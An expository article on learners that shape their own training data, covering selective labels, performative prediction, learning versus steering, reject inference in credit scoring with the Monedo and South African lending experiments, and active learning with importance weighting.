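# Exploration and evaluator shaping: when a learner influences its own data

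## How learners come to choose their own data

A lender that uses a statistical model to approve loans also determines which loans it can learn from later. The lender fits the model to the histories of past borrowers and uses it to predict which new applicants will repay. The applicants it approves then supply the histories for the next version of the model. Many machine learning systems work this way. A news site learns from clicks on the stories it chose to show, and hiring software learns from the job performance of the people the employer hired.

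Suppose the lender's model predicts poorly for applicants with short credit histories. The lender can approve a few dozen of them anyway and see who repays. It will probably lose money on some, but it will learn about a group it had been turning away. The lender can also refinance existing loans that are going bad before they count as defaults, so that the old loans enter the data as repaid. The Federal Reserve's *Uniform Retail-Credit Classification and Account-Management Policy* accepts prudent extensions and renewals of troubled loans but warns that permissive use of them can hide how a portfolio is really doing.

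The trial loans and the refinancing both change the lender's data, but only the refinancing changes what "repaid" means. A loan marked "repaid" may now be one that the borrower paid back or one that the lender refinanced before a default, and a model fitted to the record cannot separate the two cases.

The examples from which a system learns are its training data. Each example usually pairs some features, such as income and the age of the oldest account, with a label, which is the outcome the model has to predict. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make its average error on the examples, the loss, as small as possible. The *standard* is whatever determines the learner's score. For the lender it is the column of recorded repayments; elsewhere it may be a panel of judges, the population on which someone tests the system, or a reward function, which assigns a number to the system's behaviour.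 *Exploration* is choosing an action or a query partly for what its result will teach, at some immediate sacrifice, as when the lender approves doubtful applicants to see what happens. *Evaluator shaping* is improving one's score by changing the standard instead of doing the task better, as when the lender refinances bad loans to make the default rate look better.

### Selective labels

The lender has a reason to explore because it never sees whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. Its data have *selective labels*, meaning that the system sees outcomes only for the cases it chose. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues coined the term in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), with bail as their main example. A court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released the defendant.

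The gap makes it hard to test a new model where it is more lenient than past decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a microlending company whose human loan officers had decided every past application. He could check the model against repayment records when it rejected someone the officers had approved, but not when it approved someone they had rejected, because no loan had been made. Such data can show a lender that it was too generous, but rarely that it was too strict. Research reviewed in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) found that tests on approved applicants systematically misstate how accurate and how fair a credit model is across all applicants.

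Retraining on fresh data does not fix this and can make it worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this with a small example in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*. Nine in ten loan applicants are of a common type, the rest are of a rare type, and all of them would repay. The lender's model has one parameter, which ranges from zero to some maximum. At zero, the model rates both types the same. Raising the parameter raises the predicted repayment of the rare type and lowers that of the common type. If the lender could see everyone's repayments, the best setting would be zero, because any higher setting underrates the common type.

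But if the parameter starts anywhere above zero, the lender approves only the rare type. All of these borrowers repay, so the new data favour a higher value, and retraining pushes the parameter to its maximum. The applicants stay the same throughout, but the lender ends up as far from the correct value as the model allows, even though every loan it made was repaid.

### What a feedback loop can alter

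Selective labels are one way a system's decisions affect the data it later receives. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) sorted the feedback loops in 24 papers into five types, based on which part of the decision process the decision alters. All five can occur at once in lending, where a lender's decisions can affect who applies, how creditworthy a person actually is, what that person's credit score shows, whether a given loan is repaid, and which repayments end up in the training data.

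Fewer categories are enough to describe only how far the learner's influence reaches. The learner may influence the *sample*, which is the set of cases that enter the training data. It may influence the *population* the cases come from, by changing who turns up or how they behave. It may also influence the *standard* by which cases are judged.

Pagan and colleagues have no separate category for feedback loops that change the standard for labeling outcomes. Their closest category covers decisions that affect an outcome before anyone records it, such as a high interest rate that causes a borrower to default. In that example, the borrower really does default. Refinancing, by contrast, can change the lender's record without improving the borrower's ability to pay, which changes how the label relates to that ability.

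### Samples that respond and populations that respond

Rodemann, Jansen and Schollmeyer (2024), in *Reciprocal Learning*, gave a general definition of learning in which the sample responds to the learner. An algorithm is a case of reciprocal learning if it works in rounds and in each round t picks the parameters

θₜ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Y, X, θ) over Pₜ, where Pₜ = f(θₜ₋₁, Pₜ₋₁, nₜ₋₁).

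Pₜ is the distribution of the training examples in round t, X stands for their features and Y for their labels, ℓ is the loss on one example, and nₜ₋₁ is the number of examples in the previous round. The part before the comma is ordinary training. The procedure is reciprocal because f builds the current training set from the previous model and the previous training set.

Several familiar methods let a learner influence its own data. In active learning, the model picks examples that look informative and a person labels them. A bandit algorithm picks one of several actions and sees only that action's result. In self-training, the model labels some unlabelled examples itself, typically those on which it is most confident, and then trains on these *pseudo-labels*. Self-training gives the model more influence than active learning does, because the model supplies the labels as well as choosing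 the examples.

Rodemann and colleagues used the definition mainly to work out when such procedures converge. They also assume that the population, and the test data drawn from it, stay fixed, and this assumption matters more for telling exploration from evaluator shaping. It means the learner cannot change the standard it is finally judged by, so a self-trained model that has learned errors from its own labels will still fail on the test data. A lender does not satisfy the assumption automatically. If it tests its model only on its own borrowers, it also chooses its test data when it chooses whom to approve, which is how the lender in the example with two types got its perfect record. To keep the test data fixed, it would have to lend to some applicants picked at random, whatever the model predicts for them.

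In *performative prediction*, the population responds to the model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is supposed to predict. In their opening example, a bank estimates a high risk of default and so charges a high interest rate, which raises the risk further. A prediction can also prevent the outcome it forecasts, as when an app predicts a traffic jam, drivers avoid the road, and the jam never forms.

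Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that results when someone deploys the model with parameters θ. The *performative risk* PR(θ) is the model's average loss on D(θ), so it measures the model's error once it is in use. In performative prediction, a lender's model can change the applicants themselves, whereas in reciprocal learning the lender faces the same applicants next year whatever it does this year, and only its knowledge of them changes.

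Many real systems influence both the sample they learn from and the wider population. A company may test a navigation app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area, and both groups of drivers react to the app's predictions. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, use this example to study what a learner can still infer from a sample when its predictions affect the sample, the population or both. In the worst case, the sample reacts in ways that make the predictions come true while the wider population reacts in ways that make them false, so the trial looks successful but the release fails. They also prove that the more a learner changes a population, the weaker the guarantees on what it has learned about that population.

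### Learning and steering

Once the population can move, there are two ways to lower prediction error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, separate them with one line of algebra. Let φ be the model now in use and θ a candidate to replace it, and let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of θ on a distribution D. Then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

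The equation is useful because it separates two ways to lower a candidate's error. It is also a tautology, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, because it adds and subtracts the same quantity. The term before the bracket is the candidate's error on the present population, and reducing it by fitting that population better is *learning*. The bracket is the change in the candidate's error caused by the population's response. Making the bracket negative is *steering*, which lowers error by changing the population.

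Suppose a platform makes one prediction for each of 100 users. Half of the users are easy to predict, and the current model gets 10% of their predictions wrong. The other half are hard, with 40% wrong, so the total error is 25%. Learning a better model cuts the hard users' error to 30%, and the total falls to 20%. Now suppose the new model also drives away half of the hard users. The 50 easy users have 5 errors and the 25 remaining hard users have 7.5 on average, which makes 12.5 errors in 75 predictions, or 16.7%. The bracketed term has contributed −3.3 percentage points, although the platform's predictions for the remaining users are no more accurate than before the departures.

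It is impossible to tell from the overall error rate alone which of the two has happened. If the platform had kept its old error rates and lost half of its hard users, it would make 15 errors in 75 predictions, or 20%, the same rate the better model achieved with everyone still there. A test on the original hundred users would show 25% error if the platform had only lost users and 20% if the model had improved.

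No one has to plan such departures. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was less interested in a certain item on average. Users left if the platform did not recommend the item to them, and new users tended to come from whichever group was already larger. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had shrunk from 504 users to 89.

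Steering can even reward a model for forecasting the wrong probability. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is the strength of the forecast's influence. If μ and ε are both 0.2, repeated retraining on fresh data brings θ to μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25. The forecast for X = +1 is then 75%, which matches the true frequency, and the mean squared error is 0.1875. Yet performative risk is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or one third, where the forecast is 83.3%, the true frequency is 76.7%, and the error is 0.1833. The exaggerated forecast pushes the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict, and this lowers the error by more than the exaggeration raises it.

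Ordinary retraining takes each batch of data as given, so it does not search for that gain. A firm can find it by trying out models on users and keeping whichever scores best. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) prove that the benefit of choosing models this way is limited by how far the firm can move its users' data. In their model, a monopoly can have a great deal of this power, while two firms offering perfect substitutes may have none. They add that the distinction between learning and steering also holds for objectives other than accuracy, such as profit.

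A learner that influences its own data may be finding something out or changing the standard. There is a formal test for which of these is happening in systems that are still learning which goal to pursue. The decomposition does not settle the question, because steering is not always evaluator shaping. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues discuss job centres that predict which newly unemployed people are likely to stay out of work for long, and offer those people training. If the training works, these people find jobs sooner, so the predictions have changed the population as intended. The centre's measured accuracy may well fall as a result, since some of the people it flagged as high risk are now in work.

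*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes a platform that forecasts what its users will do and then nudges them towards the forecast. The platform invites customers to check the forecast's accuracy before they buy. They are paying for foresight, but part of the accuracy they see comes from the nudging.

The job centre, the platform and the lender that refinances its bad loans all look alike in the equation, because each replaces D(φ) with D(θ). D(θ) is a distribution over the outcomes that enter the data, where a borrower who has recovered looks the same as one whose loan the lender has renewed. To tell such cases apart, someone has to state what the task was and then check, outside the lender's own books, whether "repaid" still means that the borrower paid.

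## Lending: learning about the applicants a bank rejects

Lenders rank applicants with a model called a scorecard, which estimates each applicant's probability of default. They approve applicants whose estimates fall below a cutoff. Kiefer and Larson, in *Specification and Informational Issues in Credit Scoring*, derive the cutoff for the simplest case, in which a repaid loan earns a profit π and a default costs λ. A loan to an applicant who defaults with probability p has an expected profit of π(1 − p) − λp, which is positive when p is below π/(π + λ). If a repaid loan earns $65 and a default costs $155, the cutoff is about 30%.

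Because of selective labels, a bank can learn from its repayment records that its cutoff is too generous, but it can learn little about whether the cutoff is too strict. Kiefer and Larson argue that to find out, the bank has to make assumptions about the rejected applicants or collect more data. They suggest experimenting with the scoring rule.

### How the data drift away from the applicants

*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulates a lender that keeps retraining its scorecard on the borrowers it approved. The lender enters a new market with no repayment data, so it ranks the first batch of applicants by a single feature, which stands in for a credit bureau's score, and accepts a fixed share from the top. Once it knows which of these borrowers repaid, it trains a scorecard on their data. It uses the scorecard to choose from the next batch, adds the newly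 approved borrowers to its data, and trains again. The simulation repeats this 500 times, drawing every batch from the same distribution.

The training data still differ quite a lot from the applicants. For one feature, no accepted borrower had a value between −3 and 1, although the most common values among applicants lie in that range. The scorecard improved from round to round as its data grew, but it did worse than a second scorecard trained on the outcomes of all applicants, including those rejected, which are available only in a simulation. Among the 20–40% of new applicants that each scorecard rated safest, the share of bad loans was on average about 6 percentage points higher for the scorecard trained only on accepted borrowers.

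The lender would also have greatly underestimated the share of bad loans the scorecard let through. The share appeared to be 1.4% when measured on past borrowers, but it was 21% on new applicants. The past borrowers had already passed the scorecard once, so the safest third of them were much safer than the safest third of all applicants.

### Why the outcomes are missing

How well a lender can correct for the missing labels depends on how it decided whom to approve. Let X stand for an applicant's features, y for whether the applicant would default, and a for whether the lender approved the loan. The labels are *missing at random* if P(a | X, y) = P(a | X), which means that among applicants with the same features, approval is unrelated to who would default. Despite the name, approval need not involve chance. A lender that follows its scorecard exactly satisfies the condition, because it decides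 on X alone. The labels are *missing not at random* if approval also depends on something outside X that predicts default.

Kiefer and Larson give the example of a loan officer who judges applicants in person by how promptly they arrive or how vaguely they answer questions. Suppose 100 applicants look identical on paper. The officer considers half of them reliable, and 10% of these would default, compared with 50% of the rest. If the officer approves only the reliable-seeming half, the bank will record a default rate of 10%, although the rate for all 100 would be 30%. A scorecard trained on these data will predict 10% for anyone with the same paperwork. If the bank then replaces the officer with the scorecard and approves all such applicants, its default rate will rise from 10% to 30%.

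If the officer had picked 50 of the applicants at random, the data would have shown about 30%. But even labels that are missing at random leave gaps. A bank that accepts only homeowners can estimate their default rate correctly but has no data on tenants.

A bank cannot easily tell whether its labels are missing at random, because its data lacks the information needed to check. Kozodoi and colleagues mention lenders whose staff overrule the scorecard because of a court judgment that the scorecard does not include as a feature, and lenders that can no longer use a feature that an earlier scorecard relied on.

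### Guessing the missing outcomes

*Reject inference* is estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The crudest method is to label them all as bad. Another method, reweighting, gives extra weight to the accepted borrowers who resemble them. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which applicants of a certain kind have an 80% chance of rejection, so each accepted one counts 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times. Reweighting is sound if the labels are missing at random and the lender has accepted at least a few applicants of every kind, since there is nobody to reweight in a group it always rejects.

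Hard cutoff augmentation uses a scorecard trained on accepted borrowers to label rejected applicants. It labels a rejected applicant bad if their predicted risk exceeds a threshold and good otherwise. The lender then trains a new scorecard on the accepted and rejected applicants together. If the first scorecard is wrong about some group of rejected applicants, its errors become training labels for the second.

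Parceling divides the rejected applicants into bands by predicted risk and assigns labels at random within each band. If 20% of the accepted borrowers in a band defaulted, an analyst might assume that the rejected applicants in that band are riskier, with a default rate of perhaps 30%, and so label 60 out of 200 as bad. Parceling can work even when labels are missing not at random, if the assumed default rate is right.

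James Heckman's selection model has one equation for whether the lender approves an applicant and another for whether the borrower defaults, each with an error term for whatever the features leave out. If the two errors are correlated, approval itself carries information about risk, since an applicant who got a loan despite weak features probably had something else in their favour. The model estimates this correlation and corrects the default equation for it, without labelling rejected applicants. It assumes that the two errors are jointly normal, and critics cited by Mancisidor and colleagues found that it fails when selection bias is strong.

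Kozodoi and colleagues propose *bias-aware self-learning*, a cautious form of self-training. It first discards the rejected applicants least similar to accepted borrowers, because predictions about them are unreliable, and those most similar, because they would add little. A fairly simple model, logistic regression, then estimates the risk of a random sample of the rest. The method labels only the applicants with the highest and lowest estimates, and labels more of them bad than good because rejected applicants presumably default more often. A more powerful model, an ensemble of decision trees, trains on the enlarged data and becomes the scorecard. The cycle repeats until the scorecard's estimated performance stops improving.

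None of these methods provides new repayment data. Kiefer and Larson argue that the added labels therefore contain no information beyond the original data and the analyst's assumptions, and that they can make a lender overconfident. Suppose 20 out of 100 accepted borrowers default. The estimated default rate is 20%, with a standard error of 4 percentage points. Now add 100 rejected applicants and label 20 of them as bad, since 20% is the estimated rate. The new estimate is still 20%, but its standard error has fallen to 2.8 points, although the lender has not observed the outcome of any more loans. Kiefer and Larson point out that a lender could add people who never applied in the same way.

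By this argument, any real improvement from self-learning has to come from its assumptions. The main one is that a logistic regression fitted to accepted borrowers still holds for rejected applicants who are moderately unlike them. That may be a good assumption, but testing it requires data on whether such people repay their loans.

### What Monedo learned from 1,967 random approvals

Kozodoi and colleagues had such repayment data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019 and approved 1,967 applications at random, without scoring them. The study also used 39,579 applications that Monedo accepted after scoring and 18,047 that it rejected. Each application has 2,409 features, ranging from stated income to the number of clicks on the application form. A loan counted as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three consecutive months. Among loans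 approved after scoring, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

These figures and Monedo's acceptance rate, which the study puts at 20–40%, allow a rough estimate for the rejected applicants. If the acceptance rate was 30% and the random approvals represent everyone who applied, about 78% of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. However, the data cannot contain all of Monedo's rejections, because accepted applications in the data outnumber rejected ones by more than two to one. With that mix, the rejected applicants would need a bad rate above 100% to bring the overall rate to 66%.

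The usual measure of a scorecard is its *AUC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Suppose two borrowers default, with predicted risks of 80% and 40%, and two repay, with predicted risks of 50% and 20%. The scorecard ranks three of the four possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking would give 1. AUC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so a scorecard can have a high AUC and still badly understate everyone's risk.

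The researchers trained scorecards with each method and tested them on the random approvals. The last column shows the share of bad loans if the lender accepts the 20–40% of applicants that the scorecard rates safest.

| Treatment of rejected applicants | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | .7984 | 23.9% |
| Label all as bad | .6676 | 31.4% |
| Heckman-type model (bivariate probit) | .7444 | 30.2% |
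| Heckman model (two-step) | .8034 | 23.8% |
| Hard cutoff | .8033 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | .8038 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | .8040 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | .8166 | 22.1% |

Labelling every rejected applicant as bad did the most harm, as expected if about a fifth of them would have repaid. Hard cutoff, parceling, reweighting and the better Heckman model all performed about the same as ignoring the rejected applicants. This fits the earlier literature, where Mancisidor and colleagues found no study showing that reweighting significantly improved results. Self-learning did better, with about 18 fewer bad loans per 1,000 approvals than the scorecard that ignored rejected applicants.

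It did this without making the training data representative. In the simulation, labelling every rejected applicant removed nearly all of the mismatch between the training data and the population, but did not reliably improve the scorecard because so many of the labels were wrong. The best versions of self-learning labelled only about 3–9% of the rejected applicants.

### Testing a scorecard matters more than training it

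Guessed labels were more useful for testing scorecards. Kozodoi and colleagues propose *Bayesian evaluation*, which takes each rejected applicant's default probability from the lender's existing scorecard and draws a random label with that probability. It then calculates the AUC on accepted and rejected applicants together and averages the result over many draws. AUC estimates from accepted borrowers alone had a root mean squared error of .1234 relative to the AUC on the random approvals, so a scorecard with a true AUC of .80 might appear to have one of .68 or .92. Bayesian evaluation cut the error to .0111, while reweighting the accepted borrowers had an error of .1277.

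Errors of this size make it hard to choose between scorecards. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues, 2019) ranked a set of scorecards by AUC, first on accepted borrowers and then on an unbiased sample. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.0132, so a lender that chose the scorecard that performed best on its past borrowers would have done about as well choosing at random.

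In the 2024 study, better evaluation increased profit more than better training did, because the lender uses evaluation to decide how many applicants to accept. Self-learning slightly improves the ranking of applicants. With a good estimate of the bad rate, the lender can work out how far down the ranking it can lend before it loses money. The researchers simulated loans averaging $375 at 17.33% interest and assumed that the lender loses half of what a defaulter owes. These figures give the break-even point of about 30% calculated above. Self-learning added $2.97 of profit per loan, and using Bayesian evaluation to set the acceptance rate added $29.27.

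The second amount is hard to reconcile with the study's maximum gain of 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan. On these terms, a lender with Monedo's actual bad rate of 39% would also lose money. The ranking of the two improvements is therefore more informative than the dollar amounts.

Bayesian evaluation also has a weakness that self-learning does not, because it puts pseudo-labels into the test itself. The old scorecard's predictions become part of the standard for judging the new one, so a new scorecard that correctly rates some rejected group as safe can score worse than one that repeats the old scorecard's mistake. If self-learning assigns wrong labels, a test on random approvals will reveal the damage.

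In the simulation, even quite inaccurate default probabilities gave better estimates than ignoring the rejected applicants. But the typical error in the predicted share of bad loans fell only from 20 percentage points to 9, which is large for a lender that breaks even when 30% of its loans are bad. The method worked much better at Monedo, but establishing that required the random approvals.

Those approvals were expensive. About 1,300 of the 1,967 loans went bad, some 530 more than among the same number of ordinary loans.

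### Approving marginal applicants in South Africa

A lender can reduce this cost by exploring only near its cutoff. *Expanding Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2007) reports an experiment in which a South African lender did this at eight branches in late 2004. The lender offered four-month loans at an annual rate of 200%, and the median loan in the experiment was $127. Senior managers suspected their branch staff were too strict.

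Over two months, the staff considered more than 3,000 new applicants and approved about 1,700. They judged 705 of the rejected applicants clearly unsuitable and the other 787 marginal. For each marginal applicant, a computer program then randomly displayed a message to approve or reject. The chance of an approval message was 50% for applicants with better credit scores and 25% for the others.

The program selected 325 applicants for approval, but only 172 (53%) got a loan. Managers had told the staff to follow the program, but the staff had a financial incentive to avoid risky loans and turned the others down. Karlan and Zinman therefore compared everyone the program had selected with everyone it had not, whether or not they borrowed. The staff's choices would have biased a comparison of borrowers with non-borrowers. Since only about half of the selected applicants borrowed, the effects on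 the borrowers themselves were roughly twice as large as the differences between the groups.

Six to twelve months later, a survey firm that knew nothing of the experiment interviewed 626 of the 787 households. Selected applicants were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 6 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. They were also 7 points more likely to be above the poverty line, although this difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.07).

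However, an index of stress and depression worsened by 0.15 standard deviations (p = 0.06), mostly because of stress. The average effect over all outcomes was a gain of 0.07 standard deviations. One and two years after applying, selected applicants were more likely than the comparison group to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower. This counts against the worry that the loans had left them with debts they could not repay.

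The lender also seems to have gained. By May 2005, borrowers had fully repaid 71.5% of the marginal loans, compared with 76.4% of the ordinary loans to new customers. After staff costs, a marginal loan earned about 201 rand ($32) and an ordinary one 284 rand. Among applicants with low credit scores, the marginal loans earned slightly more than the ordinary ones. Neither difference in earnings was statistically significant. The managers had apparently been right about their branches, which they could not have learned from the loans those branches were already making.

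The repayment figures cover only the 172 applicants the staff agreed to fund, who may well have been better risks than the 153 they turned down. The random messages allowed a fair comparison between households but, unlike Monedo's approvals, did not produce a random sample of repayments.

In a revised version of *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) defend the design by arguing that lenders usually loosen their criteria this way, by urging staff to take more risks and leaving them the final decision. A bank holding company took over the lender before it could apply the results.

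### Exploration with a floor

The South African staff used their judgment to separate marginal applicants from unsuitable ones. *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) replaces that judgment with a rule. The lender approves everyone above its cutoff and, with a small probability ε, applicants between the cutoff and a lower bound. With a cutoff of 600, a bound of 560 and an ε of 5%, it would approve one in 20 applicants between 560 and 600 and nobody below 560. The probability limits how often the lender explores, and the bound excludes the applicants who would cost it most. The lender adjusts both as its estimates change.

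In Yang and colleagues' model, a lender that starts with biased data and never explores can settle on a cutoff that is too high. They prove that bounded exploration corrects the lender's estimates of how scores are distributed among good and bad applicants, provided each distribution has a single peak. The proof needs a condition like this because the lender sees only the part of each distribution above the bound.

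Exploration of this kind also makes reweighting more reliable. Because the lender set the chance of approval itself, it knows that each trial loan in the example represents 20 applicants, and it does not have to work out afterwards why it approved some people and not others.

A lender can cut its costs further by testing applicants with smaller loans, but the results are less reliable because someone who repays a small loan may still default on a large one. In the model, giving every explored applicant a full loan corrects the data faster, though it costs more under some conditions.

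### Where lending crosses the line

Refinancing, unlike random approval, can cause an unpaid loan to be recorded as repaid. Monedo counted a loan as bad after three consecutive months of missed payments. A lender with the same rule could offer a borrower who is two months behind a new loan large enough to pay off the old one. The old loan would enter the data as repaid and the new one would start with a clean record, although the borrower had paid nothing. Nothing in the study suggests that Monedo did this. If a lender did this and then retrained its scorecard, it would come to favour applicants who resemble this borrower, and would have more loans to refinance later.

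Approving applicants at random doesn't prevent false labels, because a lender can refinance those borrowers' failing loans along with everyone else's, and the holdout then contains the same false labels as the training data. Refinancing can also help a borrower repay. Someone who has missed a month's wages, for example, may well repay on a longer schedule. An auditor can look for the difference by adding up what the borrower has paid on all of their loans and subtracting what the lender has advanced, since a renewal that only postpones a default brings in no new money.

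Loan officers can also get a loan past a scorecard by changing its inputs. Suppose an application fails with a monthly income of $2,000, so the officer resubmits it with $2,200, counting overtime that the applicant does not work. The application now passes, but the borrower is no safer. An officer who earns a commission on every loan has a reason to keep trying until the score is high enough. The South African staff had the opposite incentive, and they refused 47% of the applicants whom the program had marked for approval.

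In this case the repayment labels remain accurate, but the features do not. After retraining, the scorecard will associate an income of $2,200 with the defaults of people who earn $2,000, and will overstate the risk of applicants who really earn $2,200. Some second entries only correct a typing mistake, so a bank cannot treat them all as fraud. It can log every attempt and check whether loans approved after several attempts default more often than others with the same final score. If they do, some of the changes were probably false.

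A high interest rate can cause a default that the lender then records accurately. The South African lender charged 11.75% of the original loan per month, so someone who borrowed 1,000 rand owed four monthly payments of 367.50 rand. Some lenders in the same market charged as little as 3%, which would have made each payment 280 rand. A borrower with 300 rand to spare each month could repay the loan at 3% but not at 11.75%. If the borrower defaulted at the higher rate, an audit of the lender's cash would confirm that the money was missing.

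Borrowers can also repay one lender with money from another. In Karlan and Zinman's survey, paying off other debts was the most common use of a loan, reported for 28% of loans. The first lender correctly records its loan as repaid and has done nothing to alter the record. But this label may be no better evidence that the borrower can afford the debt than one obtained by refinancing, and only someone who can see the borrower's debts to every lender could tell.

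## Active learning: choosing which examples get labelled

A lender has to make a loan to learn whether an applicant would repay it. Active learning suits the many other fields where examples are plentiful and only the labels cost money. For example, a hospital may hold a million scans but have few radiologists to read them, and a radiologist can read any scan the hospital picks. Researchers call the person or instrument that labels the chosen examples the oracle.

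In active learning, the learner fits a model to the few labelled examples it has, then scores every unlabelled example by how much it would probably learn from the label. It sends the highest-scoring examples to the oracle for labelling, adds them to its training data and repeats the process. A common score is the model's uncertainty, which favours examples the model rates near 50:50. Other scores favour examples that are typical of the unlabelled pool, or whose labels would change the model most.

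Suppose an engineer has 1,000 steel samples, numbered from thinnest to thickest. Every sample from some thickness upwards would pass a strength test, and the rest would fail. The learner tests sample 500. If it passes, the boundary is at or below 500, so the learner tests sample 250 next, and each further test halves the possibilities. The boundary could be in 1,001 places, counting the case in which every sample fails, and ten tests can distinguish 1,024, so ten are always enough. Ten tests on randomly chosen samples would typically leave about 180 samples in doubt.

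This search relies on every answer being right. If the boundary is at 300 and the machine wrongly fails sample 500, the learner discards the half that contains the boundary and never returns to it. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008) explain in *Importance Weighted Active Learning* that some early active learning algorithms had a similar flaw. If no available model fits the data perfectly, these algorithms may miss the best one even with unlimited labels.

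The errors of the best available model also limit how many labels active learning can save. Let η be that model's error rate and ε the margin by which the learner may fall short of it. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that in the worst case an active learner needs on the order of dη²/ε² labels, where d measures how flexible the models are, while random selection needs about dη/ε². If the best model is wrong 10% of the time, then on some problems active learning cannot save much more than nine in ten of the labels that random selection would need.

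One way around this limit is to let the model abstain from uncertain predictions for a controlled penalty. With this change, Zhu (2023), in *Interactive Machine Learning*, obtains savings like those in the steel example without assuming that the labels have little noise. Abstention changes what counts as an error, but the designer sets the penalty and the learner cannot lower it.

In *Active Bipartite Ranking with Smooth Posterior Distributions*, Cheshire and Clémençon (2026) proved a guarantee for ranking problems, which include credit-risk screening. With high probability, their algorithm finds a ranking close to the best possible one, using nearly the fewest queries any method could. The proof assumes that the chance of a positive label varies smoothly with the features, and that the learner can request a label anywhere. A lender could meet the second assumption only by lending to anyone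 the algorithm selected.

### Why queried cases misstate the error

A learner that mostly queries difficult cases gets a disproportionately difficult sample. Suppose a model classifies 100 scans, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. It gets 5% of the easy scans and 40% of the hard ones wrong, so its true error rate is (4 + 8)/100 = 12%. The learner queries every hard scan and each easy scan with probability 0.1. On average, it labels 20 hard scans and 8 easy ones, and the model gets 8 + 0.4 = 8.4 of these 28 wrong, which is an error rate of 30%.

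*Importance weighting* corrects this, as a lender's reweighting does, by counting each labelled case 1/p times, where p is the probability that the learner queried it. An easy scan counts ten times and a hard scan once. The weighted errors are 0.4 × 10 + 8 × 1 = 12 out of 100, which restores the true rate of 12%. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) points out that the correction is exact on average because the learner set the probabilities itself. The same is true of a lender's randomised trial loans.

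Beygelzimer and colleagues built a learning method on this correction. Cases arrive one at a time. For case t, the learner sets a query probability pₜ from the case's features and the labels it has seen so far, and flips a coin with that probability. Let Qₜ be 1 if it queries the case and 0 if it does not. After T cases, the estimated loss of a model h is

L(h) = (1/T) Σ (Qₜ/pₜ) ℓ(h(xₜ), yₜ),

where xₜ and yₜ are the features and label of case t. Since Qₜ/pₜ averages 1, the estimate is right on average. The learner then picks the model with the lowest estimated loss. If pₜ never falls below some positive minimum, this choice converges on the best available model. The guarantee may take many labels, up to 2/p² times as many as ordinary training, where p is the minimum. That is 200 times as many if p is 0.1.

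In experiments on images of handwritten 3s and 5s, the method matched ordinary training with fewer than a third of the labels. A simpler version used between 40% and 82% of the labels on five other datasets, and its error rates ranged from 3.1 percentage points lower than those of ordinary training to 0.8 points higher. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026) derives further guarantees for learners of this kind, whose examples are not independent because earlier labels affect later queries.

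The version that Beygelzimer and colleagues tested on the digits compares candidate models that still fit the labelled data well, and sets pₜ to the largest difference in loss between any two of them on the new case. If the candidates all make the same prediction, pₜ is zero, because the label could not help to choose between them. But if they all misclassify a certain kind of scan as healthy, the learner never obtains labels for such scans. It can still find the best candidate, though its estimate of that candidate's error will be too low.

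### When the bias helps

Correcting the measurement does not always produce a better model. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) compared training with and without the correction in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. Their learner draws cases one by one from a fixed pool, so each draw changes the pool that remains, and the simple weight 1/p no longer works. The weight they derive for the m-th case drawn is

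vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1],

where N is the size of the pool, M is the total number of labels and q is the probability with which the learner picked that case at that turn. If every remaining case had the same chance, the weight is 1. If the learner labels 28 cases out of 100 and the first had a 2% chance instead of 1%, its weight is about 0.64. If the learner labels the whole pool, every weight is 1, because there is nothing left to correct.

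The weights helped linear regression. A straight line can't fit every point exactly, so a surplus of unusual points pulls it away from the typical ones. But a neural network with about 80,000 parameters classified handwritten digits slightly worse with the weights than without them.

Farquhar and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error is too low an estimate of its error on new examples. A surplus of hard examples makes the estimate too high. When the two biases are about equal, they largely cancel, and the weights upset this balance by removing only the bias from the hard examples. When the overfitting bias is much larger, the weights make little difference.

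This may explain why active learning had worked for neural networks even though hardly anyone corrected the bias. Farquhar and colleagues looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images. Two mentioned the bias, and neither addressed it.

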